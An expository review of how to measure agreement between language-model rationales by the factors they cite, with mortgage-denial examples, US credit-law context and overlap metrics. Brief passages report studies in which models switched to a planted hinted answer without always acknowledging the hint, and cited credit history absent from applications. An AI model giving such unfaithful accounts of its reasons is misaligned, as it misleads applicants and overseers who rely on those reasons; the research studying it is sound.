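# Measuring agreement between language-model rationales by the factors they cite

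## Rationales, factors and the idea of counting what two rationales share

People now ask large language models, which are programs that generate text, to make decisions and explain them. A lender may give a model a mortgage application and get back "deny" with a few sentences of reasons. A platform may ask a model whether a post breaks its rules, and why. A *rationale* is the text in which a model states its reasons for a decision. A *factor* is a single consideration that the model cites in its rationale as bearing on the decision.

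Suppose a rationale for denying a mortgage reads: "Debt payments take up 48% of the applicant's monthly income. The credit report shows two late payments last year, and the applicant has held the current job for only five months." It cites three factors: the debt-to-income ratio, the credit history and the employment history. Another rationale for the same application, worded quite differently, might cite the same three, or two of them and a new one. Measuring agreement by factors means reducing each rationale to such a list and counting the factors the lists share. Almost every step in this process involves a choice that can change the result.

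Researchers use several names for rationales and the factors they cite. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call the texts *self-explanations*. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, a study of eight commercial models, call the factors that a model names its *cited features*. In work on explaining classifiers, "rationale" often has a narrower meaning, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define as a set of input features marked as important, without weights. This report uses "rationale" to mean the text, not the set of factors extracted from it.

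### Why one decision can have several rationales

Much of the variation comes from the way a model writes. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, explains that a model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words), typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step, the model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder then picks one token, often by a random draw, and adds it to the text from which the model computes the next scores. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible twenty-token continuations. An early draw can matter a good deal because the later scores depend on it. If a rationale of two or three sentences happens to open with the late payments, it may leave out the job history.

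Operators can turn off the random draw by setting the temperature parameter to zero, so that the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token. Two runs may still differ, because a commercial server handles many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can alter the low-level arithmetic enough to shift the probabilities slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the decoder picks. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the random seed usually cannot remove this source of variation in a managed service.

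Pawar and colleagues asked models for the three factors that most influenced a decision, gave them the same input again, and recorded the fraction of the three positions whose text had changed. When the task was matching clients to financial advisors, the fraction was 0.929 if the models named factors in their own words and 0.235 if they had to choose from the names of the 18 fields in the client's profile. When the task was rating the risk of a user's prompt, the fraction fell from 0.858 with free wording to 0.240 with fixed names. Most of the change thus disappeared once the models had fixed names to use, which suggests that much of it was paraphrase. The remaining change, roughly a quarter of positions, is harder to interpret because a model that swaps its first and second factors changes two of the three positions without dropping any factor.

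Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that differences in a request's spacing, capitalization or punctuation that a human reader would overlook can change a model's output. They also cite evidence that asking for an explanation can affect the prediction.

Different models have different learned parameters, so they assign different probabilities. Even models with comparable predictive performance can explain their decisions in substantially different ways, according to work by Bogaert and others that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite. In the study by Pawar and colleagues, the average overlap between the factors that two models cited, on a scale from zero to one, was 0.676 for advisor matching and 0.729 for prompt risk. The prompt-risk figure is higher but less impressive, because each prompt contained only three or four risky elements and each model had to name three, which left little room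 to disagree.

### Run with run, model with model, model with human

"Do these rationales agree?" can be a question about three different pairs of authors, and the same score means something different in each case.

A run-with-run comparison gives one model the same case several times to measure stability. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 college basketball games, nine times each. For every pair of forecasts on a game, they extracted the "cruxes", which are factual questions on which the two forecasts disagreed and which could have changed the conclusion. After they grouped paraphrases together, the median number of distinct cruxes rose from 4 with two runs to 28 with nine, with no sign of levelling off. Sampling does not account for all of this spread, because the models received a different combination of scouting reports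 on the two teams in each of the nine runs. Cruxes also differ from factors, since a consideration that every run cites in the same way is a factor but not a crux. Still, the finding makes it hard to treat a single rationale as the model's definitive reasons, since it is one of a range of rationales the model might have given.

Comparing two models' rationales also requires measuring how much each model agrees with itself across runs. Suppose two models share half of their factors on a typical loan. If each model also shares only half of its factors with itself from one run to the next, the score is no evidence that the models differ. If each model cites almost the same factors every time, the same score reflects a real difference between them. A study that collects only one rationale per model cannot measure agreement across runs.

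In a model-with-human comparison, the other list of factors comes from a person who decided the same case. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares the denial codes that models choose for mortgages with those that real lenders reported. *Judge AI* (2026) compares short written reasons from GPT, judges and students in a court case. The students averaged 163 words, GPT 145 and the judges 93. A longer text has room for more factors, so length alone might explain part of any disagreement between GPT and the judges. The judges also had a one-hour time limit, which GPT did not need.

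People also differ from one another. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that annotators with different backgrounds may attach different labels and explanations to the same post when judging hate speech. Scoring a model against one person's reasons treats that person as the standard. A fairer test would be whether the model differs from people more than people differ from each other, but that requires several human rationales per case, which are expensive to collect.

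All three comparisons hold the case fixed. It usually helps to hold the outcome fixed too, because rationales for different outcomes can cite the same factor on opposite sides. For example, one rationale may cite an applicant's income as a strength and another may cite it as a weakness. *Judge AI* samples reasons only from subjects who voted to affirm the lower court.

### "Principal reasons" in US credit law

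The list of factors has practical consequences for someone refused a loan in the US. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and its section on refusals, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, gives a lender that turns down a completed application 30 days to notify the applicant. The lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The reasons must "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", and the lender can't simply say that the application fell short of internal policy or of a qualifying score.

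Congress wanted rejected applicants to learn from the reasons they were given. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes the legislative history, in which the drafters hoped an applicant would find out, for example, that the problem was a recent change of employment or an already overextended budget. Someone whose notice names the debt-to-income ratio may pay down a car loan before reapplying. Someone whose notice names credit history may check the credit report for mistakes, and someone whose notice names a short employment history will mostly have to wait. If a model would have listed different reasons on another run, the advice the applicant received depended partly on luck.

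Barocas and colleagues observe that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines "principal" well. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but it states that more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so they can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". They also don't have to select the reasons by any particular method. The commentary gives two example methods for lenders that use a scoring system. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of applicants who only just passed or of all applicants.

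These methods can disagree. In an invented example, an applicant gets 10 points for credit history and 12 for employment history. People who only just passed average 25 and 20 on the two factors, while all applicants average 30 and 35. Compared with the people who just passed, the applicant's larger shortfall is in credit history, 15 points against 8. Compared with all applicants, it is in employment history, 23 points against 20. A lender that disclosed only the largest shortfall would name a different factor under each method, and the commentary accepts both methods. Two lists of factors can therefore differ without either being wrong, so a low overlap score does not always indicate a fault in the model.

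The duty to give reasons has survived recent changes in the rules. Shanklin and colleagues report that the CFPB issued circulars in 2022 confirming that the duty applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms, then withdrew them in 2025 along with much other guidance. A final rule in 2026 changed other parts of Regulation B but left the notice requirement in place. The official interpretation, reproduced in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, still requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers use *faithfulness* to mean the degree to which the factors an explanation cites are those that influenced the decision, so two rationales can cite exactly the same factors without either being faithful.

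### From two texts to a number

Measuring agreement takes five steps. *Extraction* turns each rationale into a list of factors, using a rule, a human reader or a second model. *Matching* determines which entries on the two lists name the same factor. "High debt-to-income ratio" and "48% of income goes to debt" presumably do, whereas "weak finances" is debatable. *Scoring* computes a number from the matched lists, such as the share of factors in common or the similarity of their order. *Correction* accounts for the overlap expected between unrelated lists, since many mortgage denials mention debt or credit whoever the applicant is. *Interpretation* is deciding what the resulting number shows about the decision. Reber and colleagues followed much the same steps with their cruxes. One model extracted the cruxes, and another scored pairs for equivalence, treating two cruxes as the same if the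 same evidence would confirm or refute both. The researchers then counted the groups of paraphrases that contained cruxes from both lists, and compared this with the count after shuffling the labels that showed which list each crux came from. Errors in early steps affect the later ones. For example, if two rationales cite the same factor but the extractor misses it in one of them, the score will count a disagreement that doesn't exist.

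### A denied loan and three rationales

All the steps use the same example, in which a lender denies a mortgage. The only permitted factors are the nine reasons that US lenders use to report denials to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. This reporting is separate from the notice to the applicant. The CFPB's *2026 FIG (Filing Instructions Guide)* lists the nine codes and allows up to four per denial, with a free-text field for explaining "Other". Three rationales for this denial, A, B and C, cite the following codes. The table gives the order in which the factors appear in A and B.

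| Code | Reason for denial | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt-to-income ratio | 1st | 2nd | cited |
| 2 | Employment history | 3rd | – | cited |
| 3 | Credit history | 2nd | 1st | cited |
| 4 | Collateral | – | 3rd | cited |
| 5 | Insufficient cash (down payment, closing costs) | – | – | cited |
| 6 | Unverifiable information | – | – | cited |
| 7 | Credit application incomplete | – | – | – |
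| 8 | Mortgage insurance denied | – | – | – |
| 9 | Other | – | – | – |

A and B share two factors, in opposite order, and each has one that the other lacks. C contains every factor in A and B, plus two more. Depending on the score used, C is either the rationale that agrees best with the others or merely the least committal one. C also lists more reasons than the government's form has room for.

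Comparing the texts directly, without the lists, would lose information about which factors the rationales share. A measure of shared wording would count stock phrases such as "the applicant" and "does not meet" as agreement between A and B, and would miss a shared factor that the two rationales put in different words. Word statistics are better suited to describing the vocabulary of many rationales pooled together. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) uses them this way to study how models defend calling a slur reclaimed or derogatory. Embeddings, which represent a text as a string of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, handle paraphrase better. But they give only a single degree of closeness for the whole text, which doesn't show that B cites collateral where A cites employment history.

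Closeness of this kind can also be high when the decisions conflict, because two rationales about one loan will both discuss the same applicant, debts and house, whatever the decision. Counting factors shows which reasons the two rationales share, but it only partly solves the problem, since opposed rationales can cite the same factor. It also loses detail, because a debt ratio of 44% and one of 70% are both recorded as code 1.

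## Extracting the factors from a rationale

Suppose a model gives this rationale for denying a mortgage: "Debt payments take up 48% of the applicant's monthly income, which leaves little room for a mortgage payment. The credit report shows two late payments last year. The applicant changed jobs five months ago but stayed in the same field, so this did not count against the application." A careful reader would list two factors, the debt-to-income ratio and the credit history. An extractor can miss the late payments. It can add a factor that isn't in the rationale, such as low savings, because savings often come up in mortgage denials. It can also list the job change, which did not count against the application, or split the first sentence into two factors, "high debt" and "little room for a mortgage payment".

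These errors can raise or lower an overlap score. Wrongly listing low savings as a factor in one rationale lowers the score, but wrongly listing it in both raises the score. How often each error occurs depends largely on how the researchers extract the factors from the text.

### Codes that a program reads

The simplest way to extract the factors is to have the model that makes the decision list them. In their mortgage audit, Agarwal and colleagues put the nine denial codes in the prompt and told each model to select only those that had mattered to its decision. The model gave its decision on one line and the codes on another, and a regular expression then picked out the digits. All 267,936 responses from the four models matched the expression, so the researchers didn't have to drop any.

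A program can read digits from a fixed line with almost no error, and a second reading gives the same list. But the model under study now does the difficult part, selecting which considerations count as reasons. Nobody can check its list against a text, because the list is the whole rationale. The applications in this audit contained no credit information, yet Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history for roughly half of the denied applications in some groups. The program read those codes correctly, but two lists that cite credit history would agree on that factor even though nothing in the application supports it.

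Models can also assign too many codes. Qwen2.5-7B gave applications from minority neighborhoods an average of 4.5 to 6.0 codes, depending on the state and group, but the government's form has room for only four. Two rationales that share the code for "Other" may have nothing in common, and Mistral-7B assigned that code to 51.3% of denied applications set in Hispanic neighborhoods in New York. Agarwal and colleagues add that a model could assign the same codes to two applications but reason differently about why the codes apply.

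### Factors that a second model names freely

For rationales in ordinary prose, researchers can ask a second model to list the factors cited, either quoting the text or paraphrasing it. Researchers don't have to specify the factors in advance, so the list can include unusual ones, such as a lawsuit against the applicant's employer. However, this method doesn't specify how long the list should be, how finely to divide the factors or what to call them.

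Models are cheap enough to process thousands of rationales this way, but *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) points out that they may miss concepts a human expert would find. The study examines whether the concepts in a model's explanation also influence its internal processing. The check on its own extractor looks reassuring, since the extractor found the right concept 99.5% of the time and its results correlated at about 90% with those of a different extractor.

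This extraction task was unusually easy, though. The model had to work out, for example, which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from, and the extractor had to find the intermediate step in the model's explanation, Ingmar Bergman. The extractor had exactly one item to find, and a person's name is hard to split in two. For classifying news articles and legal documents, where an explanation can cite several concepts, Bhan and colleagues restricted the extractor to a predefined set of concepts.

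### A fixed list for the second model to check

Researchers can also write the list of possible factors first and have a second model identify which of them each rationale cites. Every rationale is then coded against the same list, so researchers don't have to decide later whether two phrases mean the same thing. The second model also can't split a factor that the list treats as one.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, had a second model list the concepts in each question and then judge, for each one, whether an explanation implied that it had influenced the answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose 100 times between two candidates for a nursing job. Its explanations cited traits or skills in 85% of runs, age in 62% and gender in none. Repeating the check over many rationales gives a citation rate for each factor, which is more informative than a list of factors from one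 rationale.

Because the list comes from the question, it omits any factors that the explanation adds. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, one explanation argued that a 54-year-old probably has more life and work experience. The question didn't mention experience, so a checker would have to count it as age or leave it out.

A checker can also wrongly mark a factor as cited because it appears in the case, even if the rationale doesn't mention it. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, guarded against this when they coded the reasons 94 people gave for wanting or not wanting three sunscreens. An extractor marked each of seven reasons, such as price or trust in the evidence, as a support, an objection or inactive. It could not mark a reason as active just because the product had that attribute. For instance, one sunscreen's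 selling point was its Korean origin, but this counted only if the respondent used it as a reason. The extractor also never saw how the respondent had rated the product, so it couldn't supply reasons to fit the rating. A larger model then recoded the rows where mistakes seemed most likely, including those with no active reasons and those with many. The same procedure would work for rationales written by a model.

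In a separate test, Pandey and Jajoo asked a model to predict people's reasons from descriptions of the person and the product, without the rationale. The model often repeated the product's selling points, even when the person had rejected them. On 30 difficult cases, it found 62.5% of the reasons people had given, but only 21% of the reasons it listed were correct. An extractor that relied on these descriptions instead of the rationale might produce similar lists.

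An extractor can miss factors even when it chooses from a short fixed list. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied 141,750 explanations of requests that a set of rules had denied, such as applications for public housing. The extractor chose from the five to ten features in each set of rules. In one condition, 2% to 8% of explanations named a feature word for word that the extractor missed.

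That study also separates reasons from advice. In 83 explanations, the proposed remedy involved a fact that the explanation had not given as a reason for the denial, and the extractor left that fact out, as intended. Similarly, in a loan rationale, "A larger down payment would help" might or might not mean that the down payment was a reason for the denial, so the extractor's instructions need to cover such sentences.

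### Mentioning a factor and relying on it

A dismissed factor, like the job change in the opening example, is hard to handle because the rationale still mentions it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much results depend on what the extractor counts as a citation. In the study, 12 models answered multiple-choice questions that contained a planted hint toward a wrong answer. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer and tested whether its written reasoning acknowledged a single factor, the hint.

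Young used three methods to detect acknowledgments in the same texts. A set of 38 patterns, matching phrases such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three models to judge the texts that matched no pattern raised the figure to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgment in 69.7%. The method also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the patterns and the panel, and seventh with Claude as the judge.

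The gap was widest for sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone else's opinion. The patterns and panel together found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of these cases and Claude in 53.9%. The patterns and panel counted 883 cases that Claude did not, while Claude counted only two that they missed. *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion study, reports that the panel and Claude were both asked whether the answer depended on the hint. But the panel never saw the texts that matched a pattern, and the patterns alone accounted for 96.8% of the sycophancy cases. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from whether a bare mention counts as an acknowledgment. It is unclear which figure is more accurate, because *Lie to Me* compared the automated methods with each other instead of with human labels.

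### People as coders

A person can read each rationale and write down the factors, or tick them on a list. A trained reader should be good at recognizing a dismissed factor, but coding thousands of rationales by hand is too slow, so researchers tend to have people check a sample of an extractor's output.

Arunkumar V labeled 200 explanations by hand and compared the labels with the extractor's. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.83. A second model used as an extractor reached 0.90 on explanations from six of the models and 0.83 on those from the other 14.

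The study's main question was whether an applicant who changed the cited features could get the decision reversed. The extractor's labels and the human coder's labels led to different answers for nine of the 200 explanations. In eight of these, the explanation passed only with the extractor's labels. Citing another feature can never make an explanation fail this test, so in those eight the extractor must have listed at least one feature that the human coder did not count as a reason.

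Arunkumar V acknowledges that coding by one person is weaker evidence than coding by several, and that different extractors can make the same errors. With a single coder, we also can't tell whether an alpha of 0.83 is as high as the agreement between two people would be.

A person can check the extracted factors by coding the rationale from scratch, which produces an independent list, or by reviewing the finished list. A reviewer only has to decide whether each entry is defensible and whether anything is missing, so they could approve two quite different lists for the same rationale.

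### Clinical reasoning graphs

This seems to be part of what happened in the most detailed test of free extraction, Patel's (2026) *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, which used 50 published diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five models (two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google) worked through each case under three prompts, producing 750 written reasoning traces. One prompt was only a request for possible diagnoses with probabilities, another was an instruction to argue against the leading diagnosis, and the third was a guide to structured reflection.

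One of the five, GPT-5.4, then turned every trace into a graph. The graph's points are labels for items such as clinical findings, possible diagnoses and "qualifiers" (general descriptions like "acute-onset"). The links show relations between items, such as a finding supporting a diagnosis or counting against it. The average graph had 47 labels and 59 links, so its list of labels is much longer than the list of reasons for a loan denial.

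The extractor performed very well by the usual standards when Patel, a physician, compared 30 graphs with their traces. Of the 1,783 extracted links, 1,754 (98.4%) were correct, and Patel found none that were invented. The graphs contained 94.8% of the reasoning relationships that Patel found in the traces.

Patel also measured how similar two extractions of the same trace were, using two scores. The composite score combines the overlap of labels with structural features, such as the mix of link types. The content score is the average of three Jaccard indices, for findings, diagnoses and qualifiers. (The Jaccard index is the number of entries in both lists divided by the number in either.)

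| Graphs compared | Number of comparisons | Composite score | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trace, same extractor run twice | 10 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| Same trace, extractor with and without the correct diagnosis | 20 | 0.862 | 0.514 |
| Same trace, two different extractors | 20 | 0.593 | 0.125 |
| Different cases, clinically similar | 1,325 | 0.456 | 0.0021 |
| Different cases, clinically dissimilar | 29,300 | 0.458 | 0.0007 |
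| Randomly shuffled labels | 50 | 0.466 | 0.0006–0.0014 |

The extractor's links were 98.4% correct, but its content score against itself was only 0.43. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the second extractor, the score for identical texts fell to 0.125. Accurate links are compatible with low content scores because the physician judged whether the links were right, while the content score compares the labels' wording. The extractor was instructed to copy findings verbatim from the trace, but it still had to choose where each one began and ended. "Fever", "fever for three weeks" and "persistent fever and night sweats" could all be correct labels for one passage, and an exact comparison would treat them as three different findings. Matching labels by meaning might recover some of the lost agreement.

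The treatment of empty lists also affects both scores. Of the 750 graphs, 587 had no qualifiers. The composite score treats two empty qualifier lists as identical, which adds 0.10 to the score of any pair of graphs without qualifiers. These additions account for about 11% of the composite's value. Most of the rest comes from the structural features, and the overlap of findings and diagnoses contributes about 0.3%. So it isn't surprising that shuffling the labels left the composite at 0.466, slightly above the value for real pairs of similar cases.

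For the content score, Patel counted two empty lists as 0 instead. This avoids the false agreement but penalizes extractions that correctly leave a list empty. If a trace has no qualifiers, two perfect extractions score 1 for findings, 1 for diagnoses and 0 for qualifiers, an average of 0.67. The scoring rule is therefore part of the reason the score was only 0.43. If none of the ten traces had qualifiers, the average for findings and diagnoses alone would be about 0.65, still far from 1.

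Patel wanted to know whether models reason about similar patients in similar ways, so the study's main test compared only graphs for different patients. The composite score averaged 0.475 for similar cases and 0.472 for dissimilar ones, and none of the 15 combinations of model and prompt showed a statistically reliable difference. The test doesn't measure agreement between repeated rationales for one case, so the tiny content scores for different cases don't show whether a model would cite the same findings twice for one patient. The data couldn't show this either, because each model produced only one trace per case and prompt.

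A secondary analysis compared different models on the same case. The composite score was 0.488 when both models had the right diagnosis and 0.484 when both were wrong. Since the composite barely changes with content, neither figure shows whether the models cited the same findings.

### Why puzzle claims repeat better

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) obtained much higher figures from a similar procedure. They had models solve logic puzzles on a grid and extracted the claims from the written reasoning. They repeated the extraction three times per trace, using traces from three models. The average Jaccard index between repeats was 0.79 for DeepSeek V3.2, 0.89 for Kimi K2 and 0.98 for Qwen3 235B. They also compared each of six extractors with its own repeats, and the averages ranged from 0.65 to 0.98.

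The form of the claims probably explains much of the difference. A typical claim is that the cell in row 3 and column 4 contains a 9. Each puzzle has its own set of claim types, so the extractor mostly has to fill in the right numbers. Two correct extractions of such a sentence will nearly always be identical, which isn't true of extractions of a patient's symptoms.

The graphs were highly repeatable but not entirely correct. Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 of the extracted steps from one claim to another by hand and found that 75.5% were fully correct. Most of the others lacked a premise. This check was strict and covered the steps, while the Jaccard index covered the claims. Even so, the pattern is the reverse of Patel's, where nearly all the links were correct but the labels repeated poorly. A study therefore can't substitute a repeatability check for a correctness check, or the reverse.

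Loan rationales fall somewhere between the two. They may cite "debt-to-income ratio", which is almost as standardized as a cell in a grid, or "limited capacity to absorb unexpected expenses", which the extractor could label in many ways.

### How missed factors lower the score

A simple calculation shows how much missed factors affect measured agreement. Suppose two rationales cite exactly the same n factors, so their true Jaccard index is 1. The extractor finds each factor with probability r, independently in each rationale, and never adds a false factor or splits a real one.

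The probability that a given factor ends up in both lists is r × r, or r². The probability that it is missing from both is (1 − r)², so the probability that it is in at least one list is 1 − (1 − r)², which equals 2r − r². The expected number of shared factors is therefore nr², and the expected number of factors in either list is n(2r − r²). Dividing the first by the second gives

Jaccard index ≈ r² / (2r − r²) = r / (2 − r).

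If two rationales cite exactly the same factors, an extractor that catches 90% of factors gives a measured agreement of about 0.82, and one that catches 80% gives about 0.67. Agreement drops by more than the share of missed factors because the extractor must catch a factor in both rationales for it to count as shared.

The formula is an approximation, because real extractors don't meet its assumptions. If an extractor tends to miss the same factors in both rationales, perhaps because they are subtle, the lists agree better than the formula predicts. Invented and split factors lower the index unless they occur in both lists. For example, with three true factors and a catch rate of 90%, the index falls from 0.82 to about 0.61 if one list in each pair also contains an invented factor that the other lacks.

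The formula gives an average, and scores for single pairs vary a lot when lists are short. With three factors and a catch rate of 90%, the chance that both lists are complete is 0.9⁶, or 53%. About half the pairs would score 1, and the others would mostly score 0.67 or less.

The same calculation can be used in reverse as a rough test of what causes poor repeatability. If missed items were the only problem, a re-extraction score of 0.43 would imply a catch rate of 60%. The 94.8% catch rate for relationships in Patel's physician review would predict a score of about 0.90. Relationships aren't the same as labels, but the gap is large enough to suggest that omissions explain little of the low score. Differences in how factors are worded and divided, along with the rule for empty lists, are more likely causes.

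Missed factors also lower the score when the rationales differ. Rationales A and B from the denied mortgage share two factors, and each has one of its own, so their true index is 2/4, or 0.5. With a catch rate of 90%, the expected number of shared factors is 1.62 and the expected number in at least one list is 3.78, for an index of about 0.43. Dividing by the score for perfect agreement at that catch rate, 0.82, gives 0.52, which is slightly too high. The error grows as the extractor gets worse, and at a catch rate of 60% the same method gives 0.58.

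### Checks to report

The most useful single check is the *re-extraction ceiling*, the overlap between two extractions of the same rationale. An overlap of 0.40 between two models would be close to the maximum if the ceiling were 0.43, but would indicate substantial disagreement if the ceiling were 0.89. Researchers should compute the ceiling on the same kind of text as their main result, with the same score and the same rule for empty lists. They should also use more than Patel's ten traces, since an average over ten pairs can easily be inaccurate.

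The ceiling can be too high. An extractor that always picks its most probable next word may produce nearly the same list each time, including the same mistakes, so its ceiling would be close to 1 even if it missed a third of the factors. Getting matching lists from the same text twice is also easier than getting them from two texts that express the same factors in different words. Researchers could get a more realistic ceiling by having someone reword a sample of rationales without changing the factors, then comparing the lists from the two versions.

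An extractor can have a high ceiling and still make consistent errors, so a study also needs to measure precision (the share of extracted factors that are correct) and recall (the share of the rationale's factors that the extractor found). The standard for both should come from at least two people who code a sample from scratch, and the study should report how well they agree. Running a second extractor on the same rationales shows how much the results depend on the choice of model. Given Patel's 0.125, a study should not compare lists from two different extractors as though one had produced both.

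The report should also include the full instructions to the extractor, including how to treat dismissed factors and advice, and state whether the extractor saw the application or the decision. It should give the average number of factors per rationale, the number of empty lists, and the score for two empty lists. Finally, it should include the shuffled baseline, which pairs rationales from different cases to show how much overlap unrelated rationales would have.

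## Set overlap between lists of factors

Once each rationale is a list of factors, the simplest way to compare two of them is to count the factors they share, ignoring order. For the denied mortgage, rationales A and B each cite three factors, and C cites six, including every factor in A and B. A shares two factors with B and three with C, but C has twice as many factors that could match. Researchers therefore divide the number of shared factors by some measure of the lists' lengths.

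### Three ratios for two lists

Besides the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared factors by the number of distinct factors across both lists, researchers use two similar ratios. The *Dice coefficient* divides the number of shared factors by the average length of the two lists, and the *overlap coefficient* divides it by the length of the shorter list.

| Pair | Shared factors | Factors in either list | Lengths | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap |
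|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 4 | 3 and 3 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| A and C | 3 | 6 | 3 and 6 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 3/3 = 1.00 |

The two pairs have the same Jaccard index for different reasons. A and B each cite a factor that the other lacks, so an applicant who received A would worry about job history, while one who received B would worry about the value of the house. C cites every factor in A and three more. We can't tell from a Jaccard index of 0.50 whether two short lists differ by one factor each or a long list contains a short one.

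The Dice coefficient adds no information about a single pair of rationales beyond the Jaccard index, because Dice = 2J / (1 + J). The two scores always put single pairs in the same order, but they can rank models differently when averaged over many pairs. Suppose researchers collect one pair of rationales per case. One model's two rationales cite the same factors in half the cases and share none in the other half, so the model averages 0.50 on both scores. If every pair from a second model consists of a three-factor list and a four-factor list that share two factors, that model averages 0.40 on Jaccard, which is lower than the first model, but 0.57 on Dice, which is higher.

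The overlap coefficient does distinguish the pair A and B from the pair A and C, but it has a serious weakness, because a model could score 1.00 against every other rationale by citing all nine denial codes.

Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the species at two sites, since one site may have different species or only fewer of them. *Optimising Regionalisation Techniques*, a study of plants in South Africa's Cape region, mentions the criticism that differences in the number of species affect the Jaccard index. *Exceptional fossil assemblages confirm the existence of complex Early Triassic ecosystems* splits the Dice dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the Dice coefficient, into a part due to replacement and a part due to one list being nested in the other. The replacement part equals 1 minus the overlap coefficient. A and B have a dissimilarity of 0.33, all due to replacement,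 while A and C have the same dissimilarity, all due to nesting. Readers can therefore work out the split if a study reports both the Dice and overlap coefficients.

*Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) offers a single score for researchers who want one. The score is the Jaccard index multiplied by a weight of 1 if the lists are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has factors the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. A and B get 0.17, and A and C get 0.33. The weights are a matter of judgment. They treat nesting as a milder disagreement than replacement, which seems reasonable for loan reasons, though someone who thinks C is padded might disagree.

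None of these scores gives credit for factors that both lists leave out. *Optimising Regionalisation Techniques* describes this as possibly the most important property of a similarity score for species, and it matters for rationales too. A and B both leave out five of the nine denial codes. If those counted as agreement, A and B would agree on seven of the nine codes, for a score of 0.78. But two rationales that each cited one factor and had none in common would also score 0.78, because both would leave out the other seven codes.

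Short lists also make the scores coarse. Two lists of three factors can only have a Jaccard index of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, so replacing one factor in a perfect match halves the score. When the lengths differ, the highest possible index is the shorter length divided by the longer. A three-factor rationale can't score above 0.5 against a six-factor one, even if all three of its factors appear in the longer list.

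### When one list is the standard

All three ratios are symmetric, so swapping the lists doesn't change the score. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* defines both a symmetric measure, "resemblance", which is the Jaccard index, and a one-way measure, "containment", for finding copies among 30 million web documents. The containment of one document in another is the number of shared items divided by the number of items in the first. The containment of A in C is 3/3, or 1.00, while the containment of C in A is 3/6, or 0.50. The overlap coefficient is always the larger of the two containments.

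A one-way measure makes sense when one list is the standard. Suppose B contains the reasons the lender reported to the government and C comes from a model. C includes all three of the lender's reasons and three other factors, so its recall is 1.00 and its precision is 0.50. The Dice coefficient, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67, which doesn't show whether C missed some of the lender's reasons or added others.

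Sometimes overlap matters in only one direction. An auditor may want to know whether the short notice that an applicant receives leaves out anything in the model's longer internal rationale. The auditor would then measure the share of the factors in the rationale that also appear in the notice. A brief notice would score badly even if every reason in it were in the rationale. A symmetric score is the natural choice for comparing two runs of the same model, because neither run is the standard.

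The overlap between two lists also depends on whether repeats are counted. In Broder's example, "a rose is a rose is a rose" and "a rose is a flower which is a rose" have a word-level resemblance of 70% if each repetition counts as a separate item and 60% if it doesn't. The same choice arises when a rationale mentions the applicant's debts in three sentences. Researchers usually count the factor once, which loses any emphasis the repetition carried.

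### Empty lists

If both lists are empty, these ratios are all 0/0, which is undefined. If only one is empty, Jaccard and Dice are 0, but the overlap coefficient is still 0/0 because its denominator is the size of the shorter list. Software has to return some value for 0/0, and that value can affect the measured agreement more than the choice of ratio does.

If 20 of 100 pairs of rationales have two empty lists and the other 80 have an average Jaccard index of 0.50, scoring the empty pairs as 1 gives an overall average of 0.60, and scoring them as 0 gives 0.40. Patel used each of these rules for a different score. Leaving the empty pairs out gives 0.50 and is usually the best option, as long as the study reports how many pairs it left out.

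Whether two empty lists indicate agreement depends on why they are empty. Two models that both decline to give reasons agree in a sense. Two rationales that cite only factors missing from a closed list may disagree completely. If extraction fails for both rationales, the empty lists provide no evidence either way.

### Summaries over many runs

When a case has more than two rationales, the usual summary is the mean score over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, where n is the number of rationales. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports such means for ten models that each selected constraints from a list of 200. The same calculation applies to factors cited in rationales. Thirty runs per model gave 435 pairs, and the mean Jaccard index ranged from 0.072 for Mistral Large 3 to 0.405 for GPT-5.5. Random selection would have produced 0.054.

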